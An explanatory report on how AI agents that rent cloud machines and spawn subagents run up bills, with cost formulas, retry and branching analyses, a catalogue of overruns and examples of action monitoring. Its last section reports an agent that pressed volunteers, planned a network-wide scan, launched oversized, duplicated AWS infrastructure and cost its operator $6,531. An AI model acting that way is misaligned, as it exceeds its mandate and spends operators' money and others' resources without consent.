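# Spending caps and fleet limits for AI systems that submit cloud jobs

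## How AI systems come to spend money on cloud compute

Cloud computing is the rental of computers by the hour, the second or the request. A customer opens an account with a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud, asks for a machine or a piece of work, and pays afterwards for the metered usage. For most of the industry's history, these requests came from people or from programs people had written for the purpose. AI agents now make them too. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. Given a task, the model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or something stops it. An agent can spend its operator's money if its available actions include starting a rented machine, a batch of model calls or another agent.

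Operators use spending caps and fleet limits to bound this spending. A spending cap limits the amount of money spent, or a close stand-in for it. A fleet is all the agents, jobs and machines running for one operator or one task at a given time, and a fleet limit restricts how many there can be. A job is any unit of paid work on a cloud service, such as a training run, a batch task or a function call.

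### From prompt to bill

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out whether a smaller model can sort support emails as well as their current model. The developer doesn't specify which machine to use or how much to spend.

The agent's program sends the task to a language model with a list of tools. This step already costs money, because the model's vendor charges by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than a word, and charges more per token for output than for input. The model replies with either text or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Many tools reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. Google Cloud defines an MCP tool as a capability that a server exposes to a model "to perform an action in the real world". The tools for Compute Engine,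 Google's service for renting virtual machines, include create_instance.

A single call to that tool rents a machine. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the call requires a project, a zone (roughly, which data centre) and a name for the machine, but no price, budget or end date. If the model leaves out the machine type, Google supplies an e2-medium, a small general-purpose machine. The model may also add an accelerator such as a GPU, which can multiply the hourly price many times over. Google instructs the model to continue only if the operation finishes without errors, but this confirms only that the machine exists.

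The request fails without a credential, the key or login by which the provider recognises a customer. Google Cloud's *Use the Compute Engine remote MCP server* requires permission to make MCP tool calls, plus the usual roles for whatever Compute Engine operation the agent will perform, and recommends a separate identity for agents. The AWS server uses the user's own credentials, and AWS says the user needs the same permissions as for a direct request, so by default an agent can start anything its developer can. AWS says customers asked for this arrangement because they did not want to build a second permissions model for AI. If the user's permissions allow it, an agent can call more than 15,000 AWS API operations through the server.

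An administrator can restrict an agent's requests more tightly than a developer's. The MCP servers that AWS runs attach a marker to every request they pass on, and AWS says policies can use this marker to distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. A company could let its developers launch machines by hand but refuse the same request when it comes through an agent. However, an agent that runs terminal commands with the developer's key bypasses those servers, so its requests carry no marker. Permissions are also limited as a spending control because they allow or refuse types of action without keeping a running total. They can block large machines, for example, but they don't limit how many small ones an agent launches.

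Once the provider has accepted the credential and started the machine, it begins charging for machine time. The agent installs software, runs the small model over the emails, reads the results, and may decide that it needs a bigger machine. The charges appear on the developer's billing page some time later and on an invoice at the end of the month. The developer is now paying for both tokens and machine time, often to two different companies, and a limit on one does not limit the other.

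### Charges that stop and charges that continue

The two meters also behave differently when the agent stops. Model calls are metered calls, which means that each one has a price and the charges stop when the calls do. Function calls and batch tasks that run to completion are also metered calls. Virtual machines, load balancers (which spread traffic over several machines) and storage disks are persistent resources. The provider charges for these from creation until deletion, usually whether or not anyone uses them.

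A run that makes *n* metered calls at an average price *p* costs *n* × *p*. A persistent resource billed at an hourly rate *r* costs *r* × (*t*<sub>deleted</sub> − *t*<sub>created</sub>), regardless of how much useful work it does.

The prices in this example are invented but ordinary. Suppose the email agent makes 40 model calls, each with 20,000 input tokens at $3 per million and 1,000 output tokens at $15 per million. Each call costs 7.5 cents, so the calls cost $3 in total. The agent also rents a machine at $2 an hour at three on Friday afternoon and finishes its work at six, using $6 of machine time. If it then reports its result and stops running without deleting the machine, and the developer doesn't notice until nine on Monday morning, the machine sits idle for 63 hours and costs another $126.

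Some cases fall between the two groups. Stopping a virtual machine without deleting it usually ends the charge for the processor but not for the disk. Scheduling can also turn metered calls into something close to a persistent resource. For example, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a feature called a routine, which Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes as a session that runs on a schedule in the cloud. Each session ends by itself, but new ones keep starting until someone cancels the routine.

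This distinction also means that switching the agent off may not end all the charges. If a limit halts the email agent halfway through its work, the token charges end at once, but the machine can keep incurring charges because the limit has also halted the only process that might have deleted it.

### The limits and where they sit

A hard limit blocks or stops work when the total reaches it, while a soft limit sends a warning and lets the work continue. A soft limit therefore protects an account only if someone reads the warning and acts on it, which is less likely at three on a Sunday morning.

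They also differ in what they count and at which point between prompt and bill they apply.

| Limit | Definition | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Per-call budget | The most that one model call or tool call may consume | In the request itself, as the agent's program sends it |
| Run budget | The most that one agent task may consume from start to finish, over all its calls | In the program that runs the loop, between one call and the next |
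| Concurrency limit | The most agents, jobs or machines that may run at the same time | Wherever new ones start: the agent's program or the provider's job service |
| Lifetime limit | The most agents or jobs that one run may start in total | In the same place, with a counter that never goes down |
| Quota | A provider's limit on the quantity of a resource in use, such as processors or GPUs, not on money | At the provider, when the request for a machine arrives |
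| Account cap | A limit on the total spending of a project, account or organisation over a period, usually a month | At the end of the path, after the provider has metered the work |

Concurrency limits and lifetime limits are easy to confuse. A system with a concurrency limit of ten can run a thousand jobs, as long as no more than ten run at once. If it instead has a lifetime limit of fifty, it can run all fifty jobs at once but cannot run any more after that.

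The email agent shows why an operator might want several of these limits together. Suppose the model decides to compare twenty small models and rent a machine for each. A per-call budget has no effect, and the requests use little of a run budget in tokens, because a tool call that rents a machine takes perhaps a few hundred tokens, whatever the machine costs. A concurrency limit of two machines would block the third request before it cost anything. Without that limit, the next barrier is the quota, which the provider may have set far above twenty. The account cap comes last, and it relies on billing data that arrive after all twenty machines have been running for a while.

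TechTarget, a trade publication, recommends enforcing budgets on tokens, steps or time during execution. It says that when a run reaches its budget, the system can fall back to a reduced service, refer the matter to a person, or halt the least important tasks. Persistent resources limit this choice, because machines keep accruing charges while a run waits for a person.

### What changes when an agent submits the jobs

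Cloud bills could grow out of control even before AI agents existed. A person who rents machines through a provider's website needs about a minute for each, usually sees an estimated price beside the form, and stops working in the evening. This slowness limits spending even if nobody sets a cap. A script can submit jobs as fast as the provider accepts them, but someone can read it beforehand and work out the most it should cost. For example, a loop over 200 files submits 200 jobs, so barring a bug, the bill is at most 200 times the price of the most expensive job.

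An agent works as fast as the script, but its number of steps isn't fixed in advance. That number depends on what the model finds along the way, so two runs from the same prompt may differ a good deal. If the small model does badly on the emails, the agent may stop, adjust the prompt and try again, or rent a GPU and retrain the model. All of these are reasonable readings of the instruction, but their prices differ widely. Because no one can work out the maximum cost from the prompt, the spending limit has to be set outside it.

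TechTarget makes a similar contrast. It says cloud cost management has assumed for more than a decade that people start workloads, that the workloads are predictable, and that capacity decisions limit them. With agents, one request may set off several model calls, searches over several indexes, calls to outside services and repeated rounds of reasoning, each of them cheap. The article concludes that AI is "invalidating the economic model" behind most cost management. That seems too strong, because the provider still charges the same hourly price for a machine, and a quota blocks an agent's request just as it blocks a person's. The article bases its argument on how these systems work and offers no billing data. However, it no longer works to forecast next month's spending from last month's bill, or to look for mistakes only after the bill arrives.

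People have also been stepping in less often. In Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled. These figures come from one company whose employees know the tool unusually well. Still, they suggest that human supervision becomes a weaker check on spending as agents improve, even as people trust those agents with larger jobs.

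Agents can also start other agents, and Claude Code offers several ways to do this. A session can hand side tasks to subagents, which work separately and return a summary. A lead session can coordinate a team of other sessions, though Anthropic labels this feature experimental and leaves it off by default. For larger work, Claude can write a script that runs many subagents and checks their results against one another. The batch command has Claude split one large change among 5 to 30 subagents. If each subagent cost $3, like the email run, the same command would cost between $15 and $90, depending on how many subagents Claude chose to use. Anthropic warns in its documentation that running several sessions or subagents at once multiplies token usage.

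The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a research demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings in a common forum. Over 800 cumulative hours they used roughly $18,000 of compute, or $2,000 per agent and about $22.50 per agent-hour. Spending did not get out of control, and the money may have been well spent: the agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, against 23% for two human researchers in a week. But the nine agents together used about $200 of compute an hour, so a mistake made at six in the evening would have cost about $3,000 by nine the next morning.

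In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its internal use of AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that proposes regular public reporting on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and where computing power goes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. The count does not show how much the agents spent, how many machines they used, or how many of them could start paid jobs. Across 30,000 agents, a small error that added ten cents per agent-hour would cost $72,000 a day.

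Anthropic screens every action of these agents before it takes effect. The screening covered more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The fleet as a whole made more than 370 decisions a second, or about one every 80 seconds per agent if they all came from the same 30,000 agents. The screen is meant to catch harmful actions, and the published figures don't suggest that it tracks spending. But it indicates that checking every action in advance is practical for a very large fleet, and a hard spending limit has to be enforced at that kind of check.

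People could not do that checking themselves. Mint reports that a second system, which reviews activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to humans. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six times as many hours as its employees, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Approving each paid action would take time from the same working week.

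## How loops, retries and recursion multiply a bill

The formula *n* × *p* gives a good estimate of a run's cost only if late calls cost about as much as early ones and the operator has some idea of *n*. Neither is safe to assume with agents. Calls get more expensive as a run goes on, and retries and recursion can multiply the number of calls or machines even when each step looks reasonable. Retry loops and delegation fan-out (one agent starting several others) recur across frameworks in the 63 overruns that Khan (2026) catalogued in *Token Budgets*.

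### Loops that re-read their history

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's program normally sends the whole history again at every step, including old replies and tool results. Suppose the starting context is *c* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens. The first call reads *c*, the second *c* + *a*, and the last of *n* calls reads *c* + (*n* − 1)*a*. The total is

*nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2.

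The second term grows with the square of *n*, because the program resends each addition at every later step. For example, a log excerpt that enters the history at step 10 of a 100-step run goes to the model 90 more times. With *c* = 10,000 and *a* = 2,000, the model reads 10.9 million tokens over 100 steps and 41.8 million over 200.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a model meant for long-running agent work, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Input costs $43.60 for the 100-step run and $167.20 for the 200-step run, so the average input cost per call rises from 44 to 84 cents. Output cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps. At 500 tokens a step, it adds $1 to the shorter run and $2 to the longer one.

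Prompt caching lowers these figures a lot. The vendor stores the processed opening of a prompt, and a later call that begins with exactly the same text reads it at a discount. On Opus 5.5, writing to the five-minute cache costs $5 per million tokens and reading from it costs $0.20. If new text is only added to the end of the history, each step writes its 2,000 new tokens to the cache and reads the rest from it.

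| Steps | Input tokens read | Input cost without caching | Input cost if every step hits the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9 million | $43.60 | $3.18 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $167.20 | $10.32 |
| 495 | 249 million | $998 | $55 |

In the last row, the history roughly fills the model's window of one million tokens. Anthropic charges the same rate per token up to that point. Caching makes the quadratic term 20 times cheaper, but doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps still more than triples the cost.

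The discount also depends on timing, which matters for an agent that submits cloud jobs and then waits for them. Re-reading a 200,000-token history costs 4 cents within five minutes of the previous call. If the agent checks on a training run every ten minutes, the cache expires between checks, and each one costs $1. If every call in the 100-step run missed the cache this way, the input would cost $54.50, more than with no caching. A one-hour cache, at $8 per million tokens written, would cut that to $3.80.

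Changing the early part of the history prevents cache reuse, just as waiting too long does. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that applications that restructure or reorder their context at each turn reuse 1% or less of it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that keeps only its last ten screenshots, so the images change in every request from step 10. The agent's tokens cost slightly more with caching than without.

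*TokTier* (2026) measured the median context of two coding agents, at 86,000 tokens for OpenAI's Codex and 123,000 for Claude Code. In most calls, more than 90% of the context came from the cache. One user message led to 3 to 5 model calls at the median but 87 to 103 at the 99th percentile, so about one message in a hundred sets off a loop of roughly 100 or more calls.

*Green SARC* (2026) derives the same quadratic formula but calls the growth a failure of naive orchestration. When it replayed 8,902 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, cumulative prompt tokens grew more slowly than quadratically. Those were conversations with people, though, and the contexts in *TokTier* suggest that coding agents carry very long histories from call to call. *Green SARC* is right that the growth is avoidable. If the program limits each call to a fixed number of tokens *W*,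 the total over *n* calls is at most *nW*. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) calculates that with turns of 500 tokens and a *W* of 4,000, resending the full history costs about 6 times as much as using the limit over 100 turns, and 13 times as much over 200.

That comparison leaves out caching, which can reverse the result. Suppose the program in the 200-step example keeps the context to 50,000 tokens by dropping the oldest text at every step, and so loses the cache. Each later call costs 20 cents and the whole run costs about $36, compared with $10.32 for the full cached history. Summarising the history occasionally would keep more of the caching discount.

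Some long loops do useful work, but others only repeat themselves. *DeLoop* (2026) compared runs in which a model repeated actions that gave it no new information with runs in which it didn't. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the looping runs took 10.5 more actions on average, used 11,000 more tokens and failed 85% of the time, against 68% for the others. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the looping runs failed 48% of the time, against 12% for the others. Hard tasks may cause both the looping and the failure, so the gap doesn't show how many runs would succeed without the loops, but it does suggest that the extra spending usually achieves little.

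The code often contains nothing that would end such a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) confirmed 68 potentially endless loops in 47 agent projects, most of them unbounded retries, tool calls or conversations between agents. These are code defects rather than recorded bills, but 95.6% of them could run up model charges.

A budget for the whole run would stop this kind of loop, and it works better set in money than in steps, because a cap of 200 steps allows $10 or $167 of input depending on the cache. A budget on the input to each call makes total input grow linearly, but the loop can still run forever.

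### Retries inside retries

Software that calls a remote service usually tries again after a failure. If several layers of a system do this independently, their attempts multiply. When the lowest layer has failed *r* times, the layer above it tries again, which triggers another *r* attempts below. With *r* attempts at each of *L* layers, a request that keeps failing reaches the service *r*<sup>*L*</sup> times.

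Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a database behind three layers that each retry three times. Three retries make four attempts, so one user action can cause 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 attempts on the database. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a stack of five layers with three tries each, which multiplies the load by 243.

Agent software easily builds up such layers. Spring AI, a framework for calling models from Java programs, allows three retries by default. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) points out that wrapping the call in a retry policy nests a second loop around that one. A gateway between the application and the model vendor may add a third. *LongSearchEval* (2026) documents a research system with a retry setting of 5 for model requests, two attempts for a failed process and three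 automatic resumptions from a saved checkpoint. If each figure is a total number of attempts and the layers multiply in full, one persistent error would produce 30 requests.

The model can add another layer of retries. In *LongSearchEval*, a failed web request goes back to the model as an error message, and the model may request the same page again. No configuration file sets how many times it does this. If an agent tries five times on top of three layers that each make four attempts, it can cause 320 calls (5 × 4 × 4 × 4).

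Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because random failures cost little. If each attempt fails independently half the time, the 64-attempt stack makes two attempts on average. It reaches 64 only when the failure is permanent, such as a malformed request or a missing file. Google advises never retrying such errors.

Retries are expensive when each attempt does paid work before it fails. If a training job costs $5 and crashes when it tries to save its result to a folder that doesn't exist, 64 attempts cost $320 and produce nothing. Some failed attempts are free. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't charge for a web search that fails with an error.

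The simplest remedy is to retry at only one layer, as AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends. This would cut the 64 attempts to 4. Waiting longer between attempts spreads the calls out but doesn't by itself reduce their number. Another remedy is a retry budget shared by all the requests in a process. Google suggests, as an example, 60 retries a minute, after which the process doesn't retry failed requests. That protects a server from overload but is a weak spending limit, since 60 retries a minute at 7.5 cents each come to $270 an hour.

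A run budget would stop the pattern if it counts every attempt. The counter has to be below the retry layers, because one above them records a single call when the vendor may bill for 64.

### Repeated deployments

Retries are more dangerous when the request creates something. Suppose an agent requests a machine at $2 an hour, the provider starts it, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent's program can't detect whether the request failed or only the reply was lost, so it tries again, and the provider starts another machine. If only the fourth reply gets through, four machines are running and the agent has the name of one. Even if the agent shuts that one down when it finishes, the other three keep running, which would cost $378 over the 63-hour weekend from the earlier example.

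An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a particular machine is idempotent because after the first request there is nothing left to delete. Creating a machine isn't, unless the provider can recognise a repeated request. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that a client can easily act at most once, by never retrying, or at least once, by retrying until it gets a confirmation. Acting exactly once is harder and requires support from the service.

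That help is usually a unique key. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* describes how this works for EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service. The client generates a string of up to 64 characters, called a client token, and sends it with the request. If the client repeats a successful request with the same token and parameters, AWS reports success and creates nothing more. If the parameters have changed, AWS normally returns an error. Deleting EC2 machines is idempotent by default, but creating them is idempotent only with a token.

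The key has to belong to the intended piece of work, because a program that generates a new key for each attempt has no protection against duplicates. AWS also checks the token only within one region, or within one zone if the request names a zone, so the same token sent elsewhere launches another machine. An agent that sensibly responds to a timeout by trying a different region can therefore still create a duplicate.

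It also matters whether the model or the surrounding program manages the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what models do after a tool call times out, using four synthetic software tasks. One prompt gave GPT-5.6 Luna an extra key alongside the valid one. The model reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly all 40 times. The tasks are artificial, but it seems unwise to let the number of machines depend on such wording when ordinary code can store and reuse the key.

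If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the program can check whether the machine already exists before requesting it again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this check significantly reduced duplicates in every setting it tested, whereas agents often repeated actions that had already succeeded when they retried without checking. The check can still miss a machine if the provider has accepted the request but not yet listed the machine.

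As with the email agent's twenty machines, the way to stop duplicates is a quota or a concurrency limit. The provider has to enforce it, because the provider also counts the machines the agent has lost track of.

### Agents that start agents

Recursion multiplies the number of agents, each with its own loop and retries. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system in which every subagent has the same tools as its parent, including the ability to start more subagents.

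If every agent starts *b* others, there is one agent at depth 0, *b* at depth 1, *b*<sup>2</sup> at depth 2, and so on. Down to depth *d*, the total is

1 + *b* + *b*<sup>2</sup> + … + *b*<sup>*d*</sup> = (*b*<sup>*d*+1</sup> − 1)/(*b* − 1).

If each agent starts four children (*b* = 4), depth 5 gives 1,365 agents and depth 6 gives 5,461. At $3 an agent, the price of the email run's model calls, the bill rises from $4,095 to $16,383. About three quarters of the agents are in the last generation, whatever the depth. If each agent takes two minutes to start its children, the fleet reaches 1,365 agents after ten minutes and 5,461 after twelve, so someone who reads a warning at minute ten has two minutes to act before the fleet quadruples.

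A depth limit helps, but it doesn't restrict how many children each agent can create. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes at most three levels (parent, child and grandchild), which is *d* = 2 in the formula. With four children per agent, this allows 21 agents. With thirty, the upper end of Claude Code's batch command, it would allow 931. *AgentSpawn* also proposes a 30-minute limit per child, but this doesn't restrict the number of children.

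A concurrency limit would only slow this growth. A lifetime limit caps the total directly, and a run budget shared by the whole tree would also stop the growth.

### When the number of children is random

Real agents don't all start the same number of others. One finishes its task alone, and another splits its task in three. The standard model for this is a branching process, which Victorian mathematicians developed to study how family names die out. Suppose each agent starts *m* others on average, independently of the rest. The first agent has *m* children on average, they have *m*<sup>2</sup> between them, and the expected total is

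1 + *m* + *m*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *m*) for *m* below 1.

The sum is infinite when *m* is 1 or more. Wang (2026) uses this formula in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* to count agents authorized to take irreversible actions, but the arithmetic is the same for any agent that can start others.

The expected total is 10 at *m* = 0.9 and 100 at *m* = 0.99, and a small change in behaviour can cause that difference. For example, an agent might have ten occasions in a task on which it could delegate. If it delegates on 9% of them, *m* is 0.9. If a new model or a reworded prompt raises this to 9.9%, *m* is 0.99 and the average bill is ten times as large. The same increase of 0.09 from *m* = 0.5 would raise the expected total only from 2 to about 2.4. When *m* is near 1, each generation is almost as large as the one before, so the tree takes a long time to die out and a slight increase in *m* compounds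 over many generations.

The average also doesn't show how much the runs vary. The table is based on the assumptions that each agent costs $3 and that the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events.

| *m* | Expected agents | Expected cost | Standard deviation (agents) | Median run (agents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | $6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $30 | 30 | 2 |
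| 0.99 | 100 | $300 | 995 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | $3,000 | about 31,600 | 2 |

The median run has two agents in each of the last three rows. A developer who tries the system ten times before release could easily see the same modest results at *m* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.99, because rare, enormous runs make up most of the difference in cost. According to *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes* (2026), the sizes follow a power law at *m* = 1, so very large trees are much more common than under a bell curve. In the Poisson case, about 8% of runs exceed 100 agents and 2.5% exceed 1,000. Every tree eventually dies out at *m* = 1, even though the expected size is infinite, but at *m* = 1.1 about 18% would never die out.

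The weakest assumption here is independence. Agents in one fleet usually share a model, a prompt and a set of tools, so whatever makes one delegate too much is likely to affect the others. Suppose *m* is 0.9 in half of all runs and 0.99 in the other half, perhaps because a search tool is sometimes slow. Putting the average, 0.945, into the formula gives about 18 agents, but the true expected total is 55. If a fault pushes *m* above 1 in even a small share of runs, the expected total is infinite, whatever *m* is in the rest. Wang makes a similar point about risk, that a defect shared by all the agents sets a minimum level of risk that making each agent safer can't remove.

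Other departures from the model lower the bill. Subtasks tend to get smaller as agents divide them, so grandchildren may delegate less than children do. Wang's simulations don't estimate how much less for deployed agents.

Because *m* is uncertain, it would be rash to rely on keeping it below 1. A depth limit makes the expected total finite at any *m*. With a maximum depth of 5, the expected total is 6 agents at *m* = 1 and 7.7 at *m* = 1.1, though an individual run can still be far larger. A lifetime limit of 50 agents applies whatever the value of *m*, and at $3 per agent it limits the cost of model calls to $150.

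## What recorded overruns show

The formulas for loops and branching trees set no maximum on a bill, so the cost of a real overrun depends on when somebody or something stops it. Most public evidence comes from complaints on open-source project pages, plus a few incidents that outsiders wrote up. Companies have little reason to publish a bad bill. The largest loss in Khan's catalogue is about $2,150. Two 2026 incidents outside the catalogue cost $6,531 and about $50,000.

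### Khan's catalogue

Khan collected cases from GitHub, where open-source projects keep their code and users report problems as "issues". The search covered 21 projects for building or running AI agents. Each had at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's version of a like) and either a setting for cost or tokens or an issue about runaway spending. Khan searched the issues for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 reports that described a loss or a specific cause, or in which a maintainer (someone who helps run the project) acknowledged the problem.

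Of these 110 reports, 63 are confirmed overruns, in which a user described excess costs that others could reproduce. In another 28, maintainers admitted that a spending control was missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 are requests for such a control and 5 are mixed.

A second person labelled the reports without seeing the first set of labels. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would produce by chance:

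*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the two raters agreed, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A *κ* of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters agreed on the type of report in 101 of 113 comparisons, or 89%, compared with about 35% expected by chance. This gives a *κ* of 0.837, which is high.

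However, this score doesn't directly support the number 63, because the raters weren't asked whether each report was a confirmed overrun. They labeled each one as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. In the final labels, 82 reports are in the two bug categories, but Khan counts only 63 of the 110 as confirmed in a separate editorial grouping. Khan acknowledges that unfixed bugs and feature requests are the hardest to tell apart, and so bases the paper's main claims on all 110 reports.

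Khan also sorted the 110 reports by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Reports | Frameworks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | 12 | The agent or its program keeps repeating a failed step |
| Cost observability | 22 | 9 | The software shows usage or cost wrongly, or not at all |
| Context amplification | 13 | 7 | The text sent with each call keeps growing |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 | Stored data multiplies usage |
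| Missing budget control | 12 | 6 | The framework has no limit on total spending, or the limit stops working unnoticed |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 | Several agents spend at once and get past a shared limit |
| Dropped settings | 6 | 3 | The framework discards settings meant for the model vendor |
| Multimodal amplification | 6 | 2 | Images and other media use far more tokens than expected |

The counts are uncertain because the raters often disagreed about the mechanism (*κ* = 0.44). If both used the eight categories in roughly the proportions shown, they chose the same one for about 53% of the reports. Many reports could fit several categories. For example, a retry loop also makes the context grow, and it runs up a large bill only if no budget stops it. So although the table is good evidence that all these mechanisms occur, it only weakly supports the conclusion that retry loops are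 the most common cause.

The raters agreed most on cost observability, with a *κ* of 0.78. The 22 reports in this category matter for every kind of limit, because a limit can act only on the spending that its counter records. An operator could set a run budget of $20, see $4 on the counter and owe the vendor $60. Dropped settings can cause a similar problem if the framework removes a limit that the operator put in the request.

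Most of the money in the catalogue comes from the single loss of about $2,150. In a smaller case, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a fault in compaction, the step that summarises an agent's history when it gets too long. Khan found at least ten related reports from August to December 2025. In Mastra, another agent framework, a component meant only to observe the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in one call. At $4 per million tokens, a call of that size would cost $8, and a per-call budget could have blocked it.

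Maintainers often fixed such bugs within a day or two. Some cases are harder because the fix can cause other problems. A maintainer of the framework smolagents said the team had decided against shortening the agent's steps because this "would introduce silent errors". An agent that loses part of its history may keep working with mistaken beliefs about what it has done, which can be worse than an expensive run.

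Khan found no case in which someone prevented the overrun before any user paid for it. This is almost inevitable because the catalogue is based on complaints, and people rarely file one when they haven't been billed.

### Why the catalogue can't give a rate

The catalogue doesn't show how often runs overspend, because its count of overruns is incomplete and it doesn't record the total number of runs. Its sample is also not representative, because Khan looked for projects and reports that showed signs of overspending. The 63 overruns would be 3% of all runs if each of the 21 projects had handled a hundred runs, but three in a million if each had handled a million.

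The catalogue shows that users of frameworks written by different teams reported this kind of failure every year from 2023 to 2026, which makes it hard to blame one careless project. The yearly counts rise from 18 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, with another 15 by April 2026. Khan rightly doesn't interpret this increase as a rising risk, because the number of frameworks and their activity also grew a lot over the period.

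Khan also tried to reduce the selection problem by choosing 20 popular agent projects without requiring any sign of a budget failure. Khan read 186 of 3,461 issues in full and found 63 possible cases in 12 of the 20 projects (60%). The match with the main total of 63 is a coincidence. Only one person labelled these cases, and the evidence for most of them so far is a title and a first comment. Even if all the labels are right, 60% is only the share of projects with at least one possible case, so a project with one complaint in three years counts the same as one whose users overspend daily.

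The sample probably misses many of the smallest and largest losses. Few people report a wasted $3, and a company that loses $50,000 is more likely to call its provider than to post on GitHub. Closed products such as the coding tool Cursor don't appear. The categories mostly concern model calls. Someone whose agent leaves a virtual machine running will probably complain to the cloud provider, so the catalogue has little information about persistent resources.

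### The DN42 scan

The best-documented overrun involving rented machines happened in May 2026 on DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise using the technology behind the internet's backbone. Lan Tian published the original account, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, on 13 May, four days after the agent first appeared.

On 9 May, the agent opened an issue on DN42's code site. It said its user wanted it to join and index the network, but its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. It asked an administrator to do the registration and said it had until the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The volunteers closed the issue, pointed the agent to the registration guide and told it to ask its owner for permission.

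Later that day, the agent filed a formal request to join. It proposed to scan the whole address block fd00::/8 every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second, according to tutorialoflife's *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a second-hand summary on a programming blog. That block contains 2<sup>120</sup> addresses. Sending one 60-byte probe to each address at that speed would take about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> years, so an agent that ran until it finished would in practice never stop.

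Participants in the DN42 network usually announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate, according to Lan Tian's post. Most machines on the network are small rented servers. The community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have handled the scan.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent chose a much larger setup of five AWS m8g.12xlarge machines, plus load balancers and Lambda functions (short programs that AWS runs on request). Each machine had 48 processors and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second. The agent described the setup in a CloudFormation template, a file from which AWS builds a group of resources called a stack. It then applied the template repeatedly, which created duplicate stacks.

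This is the repeated-deployment problem on a larger scale. Applying an unchanged template to an existing stack normally adds nothing, so the agent presumably created a new stack each time. One machine of this type costs a little over $2 an hour at AWS's list price, so the five in the original plan would have cost about $260 a day. The bill was $6,531.30, about 25 times as much. Load balancers and network traffic also cost money, and the later copies ran for less time, so this ratio doesn't show how many copies there were. But it suggests that the duplicates and extras cost far more than the five oversized machines.

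The bill could have been much higher. Sending 100 gigabits per second amounts to 45 terabytes an hour, which would cost $2,250 even at 5 cents per gigabyte. At that rate, the traffic would have matched the whole bill in about three hours, so the agent probably never scanned at full speed for long.

The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours. InfoQ reports that the operator noticed the problem when the charge reached their card, and that AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

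The agent's first message and its request are easier to check than the billing claims, because the agent posted them in public and many people saw them. The AWS account was private, so the size of the bill and the reduction ultimately rest on the operator's word, and tutorialoflife cites the operator for the reduction. The word "bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title seems to be a joke, since the post is in a category called "Fun" and InfoQ doesn't mention bankruptcy.

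The volunteers may also have raised the bill. Lan Tian's post has sections titled "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" and "Trying LLM Tarpits Against This Agent". Egress traffic is data leaving AWS, which customers pay for, and a tarpit is a trap that keeps an automated visitor busy. The titles suggest that some volunteers tried to waste the agent's time and money. People may try to run up the bill of any agent that works in public, so an operator can't estimate the maximum cost from the agent's mistakes alone.

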